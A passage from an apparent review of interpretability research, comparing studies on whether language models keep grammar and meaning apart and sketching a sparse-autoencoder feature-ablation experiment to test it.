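| Kong and colleagues | Neurons | Clear in two of three models, but for grammar and general ability | Yes |
| Hanna and colleagues | Circuits | Yes when circuits swap tasks, but for formal and functional tasks | Yes |
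| Acevedo and colleagues | Sentence averages | Yes, on probes | No |
| Saha and colleagues | Subspaces | Yes, in retrieval | No |

The neuron studies show that some parts of a model matter especially for grammatical behaviour, but they do not identify separate neurons for meaning. The studies of averages and subspaces cover both grammar and meaning, but they do not show that the model uses the two kinds of information for different purposes.

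The evidence on SAE features is more limited. Researchers have shown that individual features affect agreement, but none of the studies discussed here removed a whole family of semantic features and then a whole family of grammatical ones while testing both kinds of behaviour.

Such an experiment would have to account for the families' different sizes. At layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, Guo and colleagues' percentages correspond to about 6,700 semantic features and 3,600 syntactic ones. Removing the whole semantic family would disable nearly twice as many features as removing the whole syntactic one, so researchers would need to match the two removals by their effect on ordinary text.

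They would also need replacement values for each feature, because setting thousands of features to zero could push the model far outside its normal range. For semantic features, they could copy values from a structural twin, since its words line up with the original. "Nurse" would receive the semantic values of "farmer", and "window" those of "fence". They could not copy grammatical features from a paraphrase in the same way, because its words are usually in a different order. They could instead copy values from a sentence with a single grammatical change, such as a singular subject made plural, but this tests only one part of grammar at a time.

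Absorption could still make the result harder to interpret. If some semantic features have absorbed the plural feature, removing them could cause agreement errors even in a model that represents meaning and grammar in separate subspaces.
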